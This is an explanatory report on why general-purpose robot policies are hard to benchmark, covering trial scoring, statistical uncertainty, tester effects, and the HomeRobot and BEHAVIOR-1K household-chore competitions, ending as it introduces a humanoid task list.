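# Why robots are hard to benchmark: hardware, task definitions and the ranking of general-purpose robot systems

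## What a robot benchmark is and why robots are harder to rank than language models

A robot benchmark is a set of physical tasks with rules for setting them up, running them and scoring the results. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare how well different control systems, called *policies*, do the tasks. A policy is a program that takes in camera images, joint position readings and an instruction such as "open the drawer", and outputs commands that move the robot. A *generalist policy* is intended to carry out many tasks in many places from spoken or written instructions. A robot's *embodiment* is its body (the arms, gripper or hand, base and cameras) and the commands it accepts.

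In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write a policy as π(A | o), where o is what the robot observes at one moment (images, instruction, joint positions) and A is a "chunk" of future actions, a short series of movements the robot makes before the policy uses a new observation. The notation is that of a probability because many policies choose actions partly at random, so the same policy may move the robot differently in the same scene.

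### The systems under comparison

Most entries on current robot leaderboards are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. Developers make a VLA by taking a neural network that already relates pictures to text and training it on recordings of robots at work until it outputs actions. Many of those recordings come from *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Physical Intelligence trained its VLA π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data. π0's successor, π0.5, appears on most current leaderboards.

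A *world action model* usually starts from a video generator instead, and predicts how the scene will change together with the actions to take. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes several ways to combine the two predictions. Some systems generate a short video of the task being done successfully and pass it to a second network, which infers the movements that would lead from one frame to the next. Others produce video and actions in a single step, or use video prediction only as an extra training task. Kadam and Parsa say that VLAs handle language better and world action models handle physical motion better, but that the boundary is blurring.

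Older designs split the job among separate modules. *VIA* (2026) describes SayCan, in which a language model plans and the system chooses the next step from a fixed set of skills, using estimates of which skills can work in the current situation. In other modular systems, a vision model finds the objects and a planner searches for grasps and collision-free paths.

In the last group, a general language model writes the control program. This kind of policy isn't trained on robot data, and people can read and edit it before it runs, as *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) points out. In the original version, Code as Policies, the finished program runs by itself. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) compares this with asking the language model for every gripper movement, and with letting it call one complete motion at a time and choose the next after each. All three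 approaches need a *harness*, the software that links the language model to the robot, which makes it harder to tell what produced a result. According to *CaP-X* (2026), it is often unclear how much of a good result comes from the model and how much from the ready-made functions that engineers gave it.

### One trial and one exam question

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that lets outside teams test policies on real robots over the internet. In one task, a single six-jointed arm mounted on a table has to open a drawer. An attempt at one task from one starting arrangement is a *trial*, or episode. Before each trial, a human tester looks at the live camera picture with a photograph of the intended arrangement laid over it, and moves the objects until the two match. The policy then receives the camera images and joint readings and sends back actions, which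 the arm carries out. This cycle repeats until the drawer is open or the attempt has plainly failed.

The tester scores the trial in stages. The robot earns 2 points for reaching the drawer, 3 for turning the gripper toward the handle, 4 for pulling the drawer open and 1 for returning the arm to its starting position. It loses half a point for each retry. The arm doesn't have to return for the trial to count as a success, so a robot that fumbles the handle once, opens the drawer and stops there succeeds with 8.5 points out of 10. A robot that lines up with the handle but never opens the drawer fails with at most 5. In the *reset* that follows, the tester shuts the drawer and puts the robot and objects back into a starting arrangement for the next trial. Over many trials, the tester calculates a *success rate*, which is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task, and a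 *progress score*, which gives partial credit for how far the robot got in each trial, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

A question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions for language models, is easier to reproduce than the drawer test. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, cite MMLU as the kind of standardized test that robotics lacks. Each question is text, so every laboratory can have a perfect copy, and a model tested again next month gets exactly the same characters. Answering takes seconds of computing and wears nothing out, and marking means comparing a letter with an answer key. Language tests have their own problems, such as questions that leak into training data, but even graders who disagree about an essay are reading the same text. To copy the drawer test, a second laboratory needs the same drawer,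 the same arm and cameras at the same angles. Each attempt takes minutes of machine and human time, and somebody has to decide whether the drawer is open.

Checking whether a policy predicts a human operator's actions from a file of thousands of recorded images doesn't reliably show whether it can do the task. Chris Paxton, a roboticist who has run a robot competition, explains why in *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* A robot's actions change what it sees next, so small errors add up. A good policy detects these errors and recovers, but a recording can't show this because it doesn't react to the robot's actions. Only a test that runs to the end, on a real robot or in a simulator, yields a success rate.

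### Bodies, commands and cameras

Robot policies issue different kinds of commands. Some output an angle for every joint, some output a position and orientation for the gripper, which the robot's own software converts to joint angles, and others name a ready-made skill. Yang and colleagues count this variety among the obstacles to a common test. For example, a policy that outputs seven joint angles does not produce suitable commands for an arm with six joints. If organizers choose one robot, their ranking applies only to that robot, but if they allow many, a good result may be due to the hardware.

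The models also run at different speeds. In the figures that Kadam and Parsa collected, RT-2, the 2023 model that gave VLAs their name, ran at 1 to 3 steps a second, and NVIDIA's humanoid model GR00T N1 outputs 120 actions a second. Developers measured these speeds on different computers and in different units, so the survey does not rank them. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that changing the control rate, or how much of the recent past the policy sees, changes the system under evaluation. If a laboratory runs someone else's policy on a slower computer, even a fair test may measure a different system from the one the developers built.

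The evidence on cameras and lighting is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite work in which changes in lighting and camera position lowered success rates by 30 to 50 percent. Yakefu and colleagues found that the VLAs' outputs stayed much the same when they altered and partly covered the images from a typical run. But they compared the predicted actions for one input and did not check whether a robot would still have finished the task, so the measured drops in success are stronger evidence. Paxton argues that hardware factors such as sensor placement, slack in the gears and heat often matter more to the result than the algorithm does.

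### Scenes, task boundaries and wear

Even one laboratory with one robot cannot repeat a trial exactly. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the lab was reorganized, they ran the policy again from the same starting arrangements, matched by eye, and it failed all 8 trials. Bad luck is a poor explanation, because a policy with a true success rate of 65% would fail eight trials in a row only about once in 4,400 such sets. More likely, something in the room that the policy depended on had changed.

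The same experiments show how much the starting arrangement matters. Two shirt-folding policies had similar overall success rates, 72% and 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the five arrangements and mostly failed from another. If the researchers had tested one policy mainly from the easy arrangements and the other mainly from the hard ones, they would have reported a large difference that did not exist. For this reason, *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, uses the same fixed set of layouts for every model it compares.

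The same instruction can also describe tasks of very different difficulty. "Retrieve the mug" is easy when the mug is in front of the robot. Yang and colleagues observe that when the mug is in a closed cabinet somewhere in a large kitchen, the robot has to guess where people keep mugs, search for it and open doors. The criterion for success can be vague too. Three of Kress-Gazit and colleagues watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went in, but the robot then hovered with the cup, set it on the table and tipped it over. Two of the three called this a failure and the third a success. They recommend writing the criterion down beforehand, in enough detail to cover the cup as well as the ice, and having someone other than its author judge the result, since this exposes gaps in the criterion.

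Resets and hardware wear complicate robot tests but not text benchmarks. A tabletop reset can be quick. In a test with five workers, *RoboDojo* (2026) measured an average of 14 seconds to restore a scene of five objects. A kitchen takes longer, and spilled liquid or a sliced apple cannot be returned to its earlier state. Motors also heat up, which can change a policy's results. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), a small arm running the same policy throughout lifted a cube in 20 of 20 trials with cool motors, 15 of 20 with a hot shoulder motor, and 14 of 20 with both shoulder and wrist motors hot. If a tester runs one policy on cool motors and another on hot ones, a difference in their scores could be due to temperature rather than the policies.

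Good engineering can limit some of this. *AutoEval* (2025) describes two robot stations that reset their own scenes and pause for 20 minutes every six hours to let the motors cool. Tests repeated two months apart gave success rates within six percentage points of each other. However, the stations ran only a few simple tasks, such as opening and closing a drawer, and the method requires tasks that a robot can reliably reset.

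### The person who sets up and judges

A robot's score can depend on who runs the test. In the experience of Yakefu and colleagues, the measured success rate for the same props, task and model can vary from 0% to 100%. To see how much of this variation comes from the testers, they had three kinds of tester run the same two tasks. Experienced testers had collected the training recordings and tried to place the objects as they had when recording. Newcomers had only the written task description. "Adaptive" testers knew the algorithms and tried to get the best result they could.

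The adaptive testers got higher success rates because they watched where the robot succeeded and drifted toward placing objects in those positions, which the researchers call sweet spots, while seeming to scatter them at random. The newcomers' results were unstable because they did not know how widely to vary the placement and hit sweet spots, or positions where the robot tended to fail, by accident. A developer can favor sweet spots without being dishonest, since anyone who has watched a policy for weeks knows where it tends to succeed.

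One answer is to lay the photograph over the live picture, so that the tester doesn't choose the position. Another is to hide from the tester which policy is running. The TRI LBM Team at the Toyota Research Institute combined the two in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The team ran every policy in random order from one starting arrangement, restoring it after each run, before moving on to the next arrangement. This way, slow changes in lighting, wear or the operator's attention affect all the policies about equally, as *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) says of the same method.

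The Toyota group also had different people re-mark about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials. The second markers disagreed with the first on 2.31% of the success judgments and on 6.25% of more detailed questions about what the robot had done. Marking error can therefore be small when there are written criteria, and it is much smaller than the uncertainty that comes from running too few trials.

### Expense and acceptance

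In *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, Paxton names two practical obstacles to a lasting robot benchmark. The first is the expense of running it, since organizers need either large-scale simulation or real robots, and resetting real robots adds to the cost. The second is that participants need equipment too. Paxton thinks the $25,000 robot in the competition he helped run was probably too expensive for its academic audience, and he would now choose one at less than a tenth of the price.

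The other obstacle is getting researchers to care about a benchmark. They put work into one when they can see progress on it, so in Paxton's words it must be "hard but not too hard; real but not too real". If every policy fails or every policy succeeds, the results cannot separate them. Once a ranking carries prestige, some entrants also look for ways to game it. Kadam and Parsa find that no single benchmark is generally accepted as the measure of a VLA, and that tests on real robots remain specific to each laboratory and are rarely comparable across papers.

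Testing robots in simulation is much less expensive than testing them on hardware. A simulated drawer resets instantly, and anyone can download it. But its developers have to model its friction, weight and contact behavior accurately, and a policy that opens it may still fail on a real drawer.

### What ten or twenty trials can show

Robot trials are expensive, so researchers run few of them. Tests on real robots often stop at 10 to 60 trials, according to Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Binary Success*. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) finds that papers on robot hands typically report 10 to 20 trials per condition and give no confidence intervals.

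A confidence interval is a range of true success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. If researchers computed 95% intervals for many experiments, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. For success-or-failure data a common choice is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for its sets of ten trials. With n trials, an observed success rate p and z = 1.96, its two ends are

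(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Take 8 successes in 10. The middle of the interval comes out at 0.717 and its half-width at 0.227, so it runs from 49% to 94%. The middle lies below the observed 80% because the formula pulls small samples toward one half, which guards against reading too much into a lucky run. More trials narrow the range, but slowly:

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
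|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 232 of 290 | 80% | 75% to 84% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |

When a policy succeeds in 19 of 20 trials, the confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about one in a hundred attempts to nearly one in four. That difference would matter a good deal to someone who wanted the robot at home.

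Comparing two policies takes more trials still, since both results are uncertain. Suppose that one policy truly succeeds 80% of the time and another 70%. The usual standard asks for a test that declares a difference between equal policies only 5% of the time and detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time (its "power"). The number of trials each policy needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

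The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. The two products measure how much the results scatter. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the policies, so halving the gap requires about four times as many trials. If setup, attempt and scoring take six minutes per trial, running 290 trials for each of two policies takes 58 hours for one task on one robot. Telling 60% from 70%, in the middle of the scale, takes slightly more trials, about 356 per policy, according to the calculation in *Physical AI*.

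Pooling tasks helps because ten trials on each of 30 tasks make 300 trials, enough for a fairly precise average. Each task's own result is still a rough indication, as *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark that runs ten trials per task, warns. The average then measures performance on that particular mix of tasks.

Running both policies from the same starting arrangements can also reduce the number of trials needed. Some arrangements are easy or hard for both policies, and matching keeps that variation out of the comparison. By the formula above, distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 60% one takes about 79 trials per policy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that detecting a twenty-point gap takes 57 matched pairs, but notes that the number depends on how often one policy succeeds where the other fails.

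Readers who compare published intervals by eye can also be too cautious. As the TRI team points out, two intervals may overlap even when a direct test would find a difference between the policies. All these formulas also assume that the trials are independent. Twenty trials run in one afternoon with the same tester and the same warm motor share the same chance conditions, so the true uncertainty is usually larger than the formula gives.

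### Success rate against progress score

A success rate doesn't show how much of a task a policy completed. As Snyder and colleagues remark, a policy that gets through 90% of a task every time scores 0%, the same as one that never moves. Partial credit distinguishes the two, and it can also show where a policy goes wrong. In a pancake task that Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran, one policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials. It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake all 23 times, but had trouble lifting the pancake afterward.

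The extra detail saves trials. Snyder and colleagues devised a test that lets the tester stop as soon as there is enough evidence. The tester keeps a running number that starts at 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by 1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score). Scores and ξ both lie between 0 and 1, and ξ sets how strongly each pair counts. If the new policy is no better, the number does not grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore stop when it reaches 20 and conclude that the new policy is better.

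They applied this to Toyota's real-robot data, in which two policies had each done five tasks 50 times, for a total of 500 trials. Their own test needed 286 trials with progress scores, while the best stopping rule using only success and failure would have needed 376. On one task, cutting an apple into slices, 50 trials of each policy were too few to separate the success rates, but progress scores separated the policies after 29.

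But the two measures answer different questions, and they can put policies in opposite order. Among the results of Yakefu and colleagues is a task in which an arm folds a dishcloth twice and puts it aside. Each policy had ten trials, with up to 10 points for each:

| Policy | Success rate | Progress score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 20% | 24 |
| π0 | 0% | 32 |

π0.5 ranks higher by success rate, with two finished cloths to π0's none, but π0 ranks higher by progress score. Two successes can bring at most 20 points, so π0.5 may have earned as few as 4 points in its other eight trials together, whereas π0 averaged about 3 points a trial without ever finishing. Someone who wants folded dishcloths should prefer π0.5, though a researcher looking for a policy to train further might have reason to pick π0. Neither should be confident after ten trials, since the Wilson intervals for the success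 rates are 6% to 51% for π0.5 and 0% to 28% for π0.

The progress ranking also depends on how many points each stage was assigned before the test. If most of the points were on the final stage, π0.5 would rank ahead on both measures. Partial credit also misses some of what people notice. In RoboArena, a network of laboratories that compares two policies at a time, evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved faster or hesitated less (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, *RoboArena*, 2025).

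## HomeRobot and BEHAVIOR-1K: household chores as test tasks

Scoring a household robot requires choosing the chores and defining when each one is done, which HomeRobot and BEHAVIOR-1K do in nearly opposite ways. HomeRobot tests robots on one kind of chore, carrying an object from one piece of furniture to another, in many different homes. BEHAVIOR-1K has 1,000 simulated chores, many of which involve several rooms, multiple objects and steps that must be done in the right order.

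### One errand in many homes

In *HomeRobot*, Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues (2023) gave every instruction the same form: move a certain object from one kind of furniture to another, such as a cup from a couch to a chair. They call this open-vocabulary mobile manipulation. "Mobile" means the robot drives around the home, which it has not seen before, and "open-vocabulary" means the object can be any small household item, including kinds that never appeared in training. Paxton, one of the developers, explains in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* that the instruction names the first piece of furniture as a hint, because a low-resolution camera may not show a small object across a room.

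Scoring divides the task into four stages: finding the object, picking it up, finding the second piece of furniture and putting the object on it. A trial succeeds only if the robot completes all four. Each completed stage also earns a quarter of the partial score, which is used to break ties.

Most HomeRobot testing uses a simulator called Habitat, with 60 furnished homes and 2,535 objects of 129 kinds. HomeRobot keeps some homes and objects out of the training set, so a policy can't succeed by memorizing a floor plan. Habitat does not simulate the gripper closing on an object. The policy issues a ready-made "pick" command instead, so the simulated score measures searching, driving and placing much better than grasping.

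The real-world tests took place in a three-room apartment with a sofa, a kitchen table, a counter and a TV stand. The robot was the Stretch, a lightweight wheeled machine with one arm that cost about $25,000. Yenamandra and colleagues ran two systems of their own there, 20 times each. One used hand-written rules and a motion planner, and succeeded 3 times (15%). The other used skills trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and succeeded 4 times (20%). The 95% Wilson intervals are 5% to 36% and 8% to 42%, so the experiment doesn't show which system was better. Each system found the object in 14 of its 20 runs, but picked it up and reached the right furniture in only 6.

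The simulated results suggest that vision is the main problem. The trained system succeeded in 14.8% of trials when the simulator supplied exact labels for which pixels belonged to which object, but in 0.4% when it relied on Detic, an object detector that accepts arbitrary names. Success rates with Detic were higher in the real apartment, but that test used one home and eight kinds of object, so the simulated and real results aren't directly comparable.

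### The 2023 competition

The developers then ran a competition, described in *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues, 2024). It attracted 61 teams, largely because nobody needed a robot to take part. Teams downloaded the simulator and a working example system, improved whichever part they liked and uploaded their program in a standard software package. The organizers ran these programs on homes and objects that the teams had never seen. None of the teams that answered a later survey, including all three finalists, had access to a Stretch.

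Testing on the real robot was much harder to scale. The organizers had one apartment, which was expensive to set up, and they needed about ten hours of work to test five systems three times each. They therefore used the simulated round as a qualifier and admitted only the top three teams. The other two systems were their own:

| System | Simulated homes, 250 trials | Real apartment, 3 trials |
|---|---|---|
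| UniTeam (winner) | 10.8% | 1 success |
| Rulai | 3.2% | 0 successes |
| KuzHum | 2.4% | 0 successes |
| Organizers' rule-based system | 0.8% | 1 success |
| Organizers' trained system | 0.0% | 2 successes |

UniTeam's lead in simulation is too large to be luck. It succeeded in 27 of 250 trials, which gives an interval of 8% to 15%, while Rulai's 8 successes give 2% to 6%. Yenamandra and colleagues call the simulated results predictive of the real ones because UniTeam had a successful real run, but the system that did best in the real apartment had failed all 250 simulated trials. Three real trials can't establish that the simulated ranking was wrong either, since one success in three is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 6% to 79%, and two in three with 21% to 94%. The organizers had also already run their own systems on a real Stretch, which the finalists had no chance to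 do.

Even for this simple errand, the competition report gives two different rules for when collisions count as failure. Under its general scoring rules, a real robot fails as soon as it hits the furniture or walls. But its account of the apartment tests says the organizers stopped a trial after three collisions. A robot that brushed a chair once but made the delivery correctly would fail only under the first rule.

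UniTeam won with a modular system and trained no part of it for the competition. It used the same Detic detector as the organizers' example systems but added error checking. The example systems ran their skills in order and never retried one. UniTeam's program checked whether each step had worked and, if not, tried again or went back to an earlier step. It required higher detection confidence for the destination than for the object, and it ignored "tables" at floor level because the detector sometimes mistook the floor for a table. It also marked each collision on its map so that the robot didn't repeat the same movement. Other teams said they had run out of time to make learned skills work, and that choosing the rewards for reinforcement learning was difficult. The result therefore shows that error checking was effective given a few months of development in 2023. It is only weak evidence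 about today's VLAs, which developers train on far more robot data.

Paxton later called the competition a "middling success". The task was too hard for the learning methods of the time, and the organizers spent much of their effort tracking down simulator bugs and adjusting the environments so that training worked at all. Paxton would now choose a much cheaper robot, such as the XLeRobot or BracketBot, and write instructions for home testing. With a robot that every laboratory can afford and shared rules for scattering objects around a room, the teams could run the real trials themselves.

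### Letting people choose the chores

HomeRobot's developers chose its errand themselves, while Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the public to choose the tasks in *BEHAVIOR-1K*. They collected about 2,000 activities from time-use surveys, which record how people spend their day, and from the how-to site WikiHow. Then 1,461 people in the United States, recruited through an online job platform, rated how much they would like a robot to do these activities. Each activity received fifty ratings on a ten-point scale. Tedious work such as scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked highest, and recreation such as playing games ranked lowest.

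BEHAVIOR-1K consists of the 909 activities with the highest survey ratings and 91 from an earlier version. Cleaning and cooking each account for about 200 of them. The ratings measure how much people want help with a chore, which may differ from how often it comes up or how well it tests a robot. The competitions have so far used only 100 of the 1,000 chores, so their scores don't directly reflect the survey's priorities.

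These chores need a more elaborate simulator than HomeRobot's, so the developers built OmniGibson, which has 50 scenes and more than 9,000 objects. It simulates liquids and cloth, and tracks whether objects are hot, soaked, dirty or switched on. Some of this follows simple rules rather than real physics. For example, an object warms up when it is near a heat source that is on. According to Li and colleagues, Habitat 2.0, an earlier version of HomeRobot's simulator, could support only 23% of the activities.

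### Writing down when a chore is done

*BEHAVIOR* (2021), the earlier version with 100 chores, points out that what counts as doing a chore can vary with the time, the place and the person. To fix what counts, ordinary people write a definition of each activity in a simple logical language. A definition lists the objects, the conditions that hold at the start and the conditions that must hold at the end. For example, some food might be frozen at the start and have to be cooked and on top of a plate at the end.

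The simulator can create any number of starting arrangements that fit the start conditions, and it can check the goal without a human judge. The robot may cook the food in any way and put it anywhere on the plate. In the ice-pouring test from the previous section, three researchers watched the same robot and disagreed about whether it had succeeded. The simulator's checker always gives the same result for the same final scene, because whoever wrote the conditions has already decided what counts as success.

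Gift baskets are a convenient example. In the call for entries to the first BEHAVIOR Challenge, one goal condition for this chore is that all the candles must end up inside the baskets. In logical form, this reads

for every candle c, there is a basket b such that inside(c, b)

Suppose there are four candles and four baskets, ignoring the other gifts. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 ways to distribute the candles, and all of them satisfy the condition. Only 24 put one candle in each basket, which is presumably what someone making gifts wants. A robot passes even if it drops all four candles into one basket, leaves them underneath heavier gifts, or knocks over a lamp on the way, because the condition covers only where the candles are at the end.

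Some good results fail the same test because the candle is not inside a basket. A person might sensibly tie a tall candle to the basket's handle with a ribbon, or leave the candle out of a basket for a family with a toddler.

The author could write a stricter condition requiring exactly one candle in each basket, which would rule out the single overfull basket but still not deal with the ribbon or the family with the toddler. More conditions could cover the lamp and the order of the gifts, but each needs a property the simulator can measure, and each rules out another arrangement that a reasonable person would accept. In *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, Paxton counts success criteria among the things that make simulated tasks laborious to write, and says the work gets harder as the number of tasks grows. Some researchers measure side effects separately. In *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*,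 He, Ye and colleagues (2026) mention work by Rasouli and colleagues that scores how safely a robot handles objects and how it affects the things around them.

### Partial credit

BEHAVIOR's competitions rank entries by a progress score called Q. For one trial it is

Q = (goal conditions that hold at the end) ÷ (all goal conditions)

The organizers average Q over the trials of each task and then over the tasks. If a goal can be met in several ways, the score uses the one that the final scene matches best, as the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* explains.

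In the candle example, the wording of the goal changes the score even when the robot and the final scene are the same. If the robot puts all four candles into one basket, it meets the original condition, because every candle is inside some basket, and Q is 4/4 = 1. Under the stricter condition, Q is 0/4 = 0, because none of the four baskets holds exactly one candle.

Every condition also counts equally, whether it takes ten seconds or five minutes to meet, and a condition that is almost met earns nothing. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report that their system scored 0 in all eight trials of two chores that involve attaching parts. One of these chores was fixing a camera to a tripod, where a camera just short of the mount would score the same as one still lying on the table. Partial credit is therefore much more informative for chores with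 many separate conditions, such as putting away a dozen items, than for a single precise step.

### The 2025 and 2026 challenges

The first BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) used 50 of the chores and attracted 18 teams. The robot had a wheeled base, a bending torso and two arms. The organizers provided 10,000 teleoperated recordings, 200 for each chore, and the average recording lasted more than six minutes.

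The Robot Learning Collective, an independent team, won with a Q of 0.260 on hidden test arrangements and completed the whole chore in 12.4% of trials. NVIDIA's Comet team came second with 0.251 and 11.4%. Both teams had adapted π0.5. With 500 hidden trials each, the confidence intervals for full success are about 10% to 16% and 9% to 15% respectively, so their order is uncertain.

The ranking also depended on the measure. The Robot Learning Collective, the eventual winner, had the highest Q on the public test arrangements but would have placed fourth there by number of chores completed.

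For 2026, the BEHAVIOR Challenge doubled the number of chores to 100 and the number of recordings to 20,000. It also tightened some rules. The time limit for each trial fell from twice the length of the average human recording to 1.5 times. Policies could use only camera images, depth and joint readings, whereas in 2025 the simulator had also given them an outline of every object in view.

He and colleagues, at the Chinese company Intellifusion, took second place with a world action model built on NVIDIA's Cosmos 3. The organizers tested it 20 times on each chore. A system called A²-MEAS scored slightly higher in its developers' own records of the public arrangements, in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026). The 2025 winners came ninth. The last column of the table follows from the other two, since every completed trial has a Q of 1:

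| Entry | Arrangements | Q | Whole chore completed | Average Q of uncompleted trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, 2025 winner | 50 chores, hidden | 0.260 | 12.4% | 0.16 |
| Robot Learning Collective, ninth in 2026 | 100 chores, public | 0.446 | 27.3% | 0.24 |
| Intellifusion, second in 2026 | 100 chores, hidden | 0.615 | 41.2% | 0.35 |
| A²-MEAS, 2026 | 100 chores, public | 0.641 | 45.4% | 0.34 |

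Within a year, the share of completed chores among the leading entries more than tripled. Easier new chores seem to explain only a little of this improvement. The learned policy of Larchenko and colleagues, the core of the Robot Learning Collective, raised its score from 0.260 to 0.371 on the 50 chores that both years shared, despite the shorter time limit. It averaged 0.392 over all 100 chores, which implies about 0.41 on the new ones, so these were slightly easier for it.

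The same team reviewed ten chores from both years and found about half as many failures in 2026 in which the robot did things in the wrong order. Failures of dexterity, mostly inaccurate picking up and placing, stayed about as common. Some of the 2025 failures came from the training recordings, in which the people controlling the robot had often kept moving after the goal conditions were met. Training on these extra movements often led the 2025 policy to stop too early, so the team removed them for 2026.

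### What helped the 2026 entries

Several of the best results involved specialization. A²-MEAS reported a Q of 0.460 with one model for all chores and 0.604 with several models. Intellifusion trained add-on modules for groups of similar chores and for skills such as picking and opening, and tuned the timing of movements for each chore. This is legitimate because the rules list the chores in advance, but the resulting scores reflect both a team's preparation for these 100 chores and the general quality of its policy.

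Larchenko and colleagues also tested a general language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 14 chores. It first practiced each chore on training arrangements, where it could save and restore the scene and study the human recordings. In the test it kept its notes but no longer had these tools. It reached an average Q of 0.639 on the 14 chores, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy. The team had picked chores where the policy was weak and, in most cases, where the language model had done better in its own trials, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random selection. A typical trial took 38 minutes and cost tens of dollars.

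The time limits allow for systems this slow. The simulator runs 30 steps per simulated second, and the rules allow one second of computing per step. The longest chore can therefore take almost 11 hours of computing for about 22 minutes of simulated activity. The simulation pauses while the policy computes its next action, but in a real kitchen the water would keep boiling, so a high rank doesn't show that a system could run a real robot at a useful speed.

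The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* for 2026 also let teams use either the standard robot or any other that works in the simulator. A team could therefore rank higher because its robot's body suited the tasks better, even if its policy was worse.

Running so many chores on complicated software also produced bugs like those Paxton remembers from HomeRobot. During the 2026 contest, the organizers corrected faulty speed readings and depth videos in the training data, and a fault in how the simulator handled lights being on or off. The same policy can get different results from the same starting arrangement, so the organizers banned teams from repeating trials and submitting the best ones. They also hid the leaderboard during the final week to discourage what the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) announcement calls "leaderboard farming". They retested only the top entries on hidden arrangements,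 so the lower ranks, including the Robot Learning Collective's ninth place, are based on results the teams reported themselves.

### One skill or a hundred chores

A success rate of 41% on whole chores sounds far better than HomeRobot's 10.8% for moving a single object, but the two tests ask for different things:

| | HomeRobot, 2023 | BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Carry one object between two kinds of furniture | 100 chores with several steps each |
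| Homes in the test | New to the policy | Seven scenes that entrants know |
| Preparation | General practice in other homes | 200 human recordings of each chore |
| Picking things up | Ready-made command in simulation | Policy moves the arm and gripper |
| Real robot | Three trials per finalist | None |

HomeRobot tests whether a policy can handle unfamiliar homes and objects. Its task is simple enough to repeat on a real robot, and a failure at a given stage is easy to interpret. But a policy could master the task without being able to open a fridge or wipe a table.

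BEHAVIOR tests whether a policy can get through a long chore in which early mistakes spoil later steps. It requires much less adaptation to new surroundings, because the policy has trained on the same chores and houses, and the test mainly changes the states and positions of objects and the robot's starting position. Those changes can still matter a lot. In the 2026 contest, the tray stood at one height in the fridge in all 199 training recordings of cooking bacon, but on a shelf about 41 centimeters lower in seven of the ten public test arrangements. Larchenko and colleagues scored 0.757 on this chore in 2025 and zero in 2026. The lower shelf probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because they also failed in the other three arrangements.

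A policy can also do well at BEHAVIOR without understanding language. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026), which compares several benchmarks, notes that BEHAVIOR-1K's goals are fixed logical formulas rather than requests in a user's own words. The organizers have since published a written description of all 100 chores, but Larchenko and colleagues' policy does not take it as input. The policy receives a code for each chore and has learned what to do for that code. HomeRobot's rigid sentence at least requires the robot to connect an object's name with something it sees.

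HomeRobot gives better evidence of whether a robot could start work in an unfamiliar home, while BEHAVIOR gives better evidence of whether it could complete a whole chore in a home it already knows. BEHAVIOR is also far cheaper to repeat. Larchenko and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of their learned policy in about 20 hours on eight rented machines, for around $300. HomeRobot's organizers spent about 10 hours on 15 real trials. BEHAVIOR's low price makes it possible to measure small improvements, but none of the BEHAVIOR scores above includes a trial on a real robot.

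MolmoSpaces, a newer open-source platform from the research institute AI2, supports several simulators and training methods. Its leaderboard covers a range of tasks, some of them for mobile robots. Paxton finds this range more interesting than the picking and placing that dominates other leaderboards, but notes that the images look less realistic and that all the tests are simulated. The entrants also differ from those on other leaderboards, and include hybrid systems such as TiPToP, in which a planner works out the robot's movements with help from large pretrained models. UniTeam similarly combined a planner with a pretrained detector in 2023. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The rooms and lighting change between practice and test.

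## The Humanoid Olympic Games: one list of chores for any robot

A robot benchmark can be a list of tasks, with no robot, simulator or test apartment supplied. In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist at Robust AI, published such a list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, with 15 everyday tasks, and offered a medal to the first team to film its robot doing each one. He also filmed himself doing each task, so entrants could see what to do and how long a person takes.

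| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Enter a push door with a round knob | Enter a self-closing push door with a lever handle | Enter a self-closing pull door with a lever handle |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Open a lock with a key |
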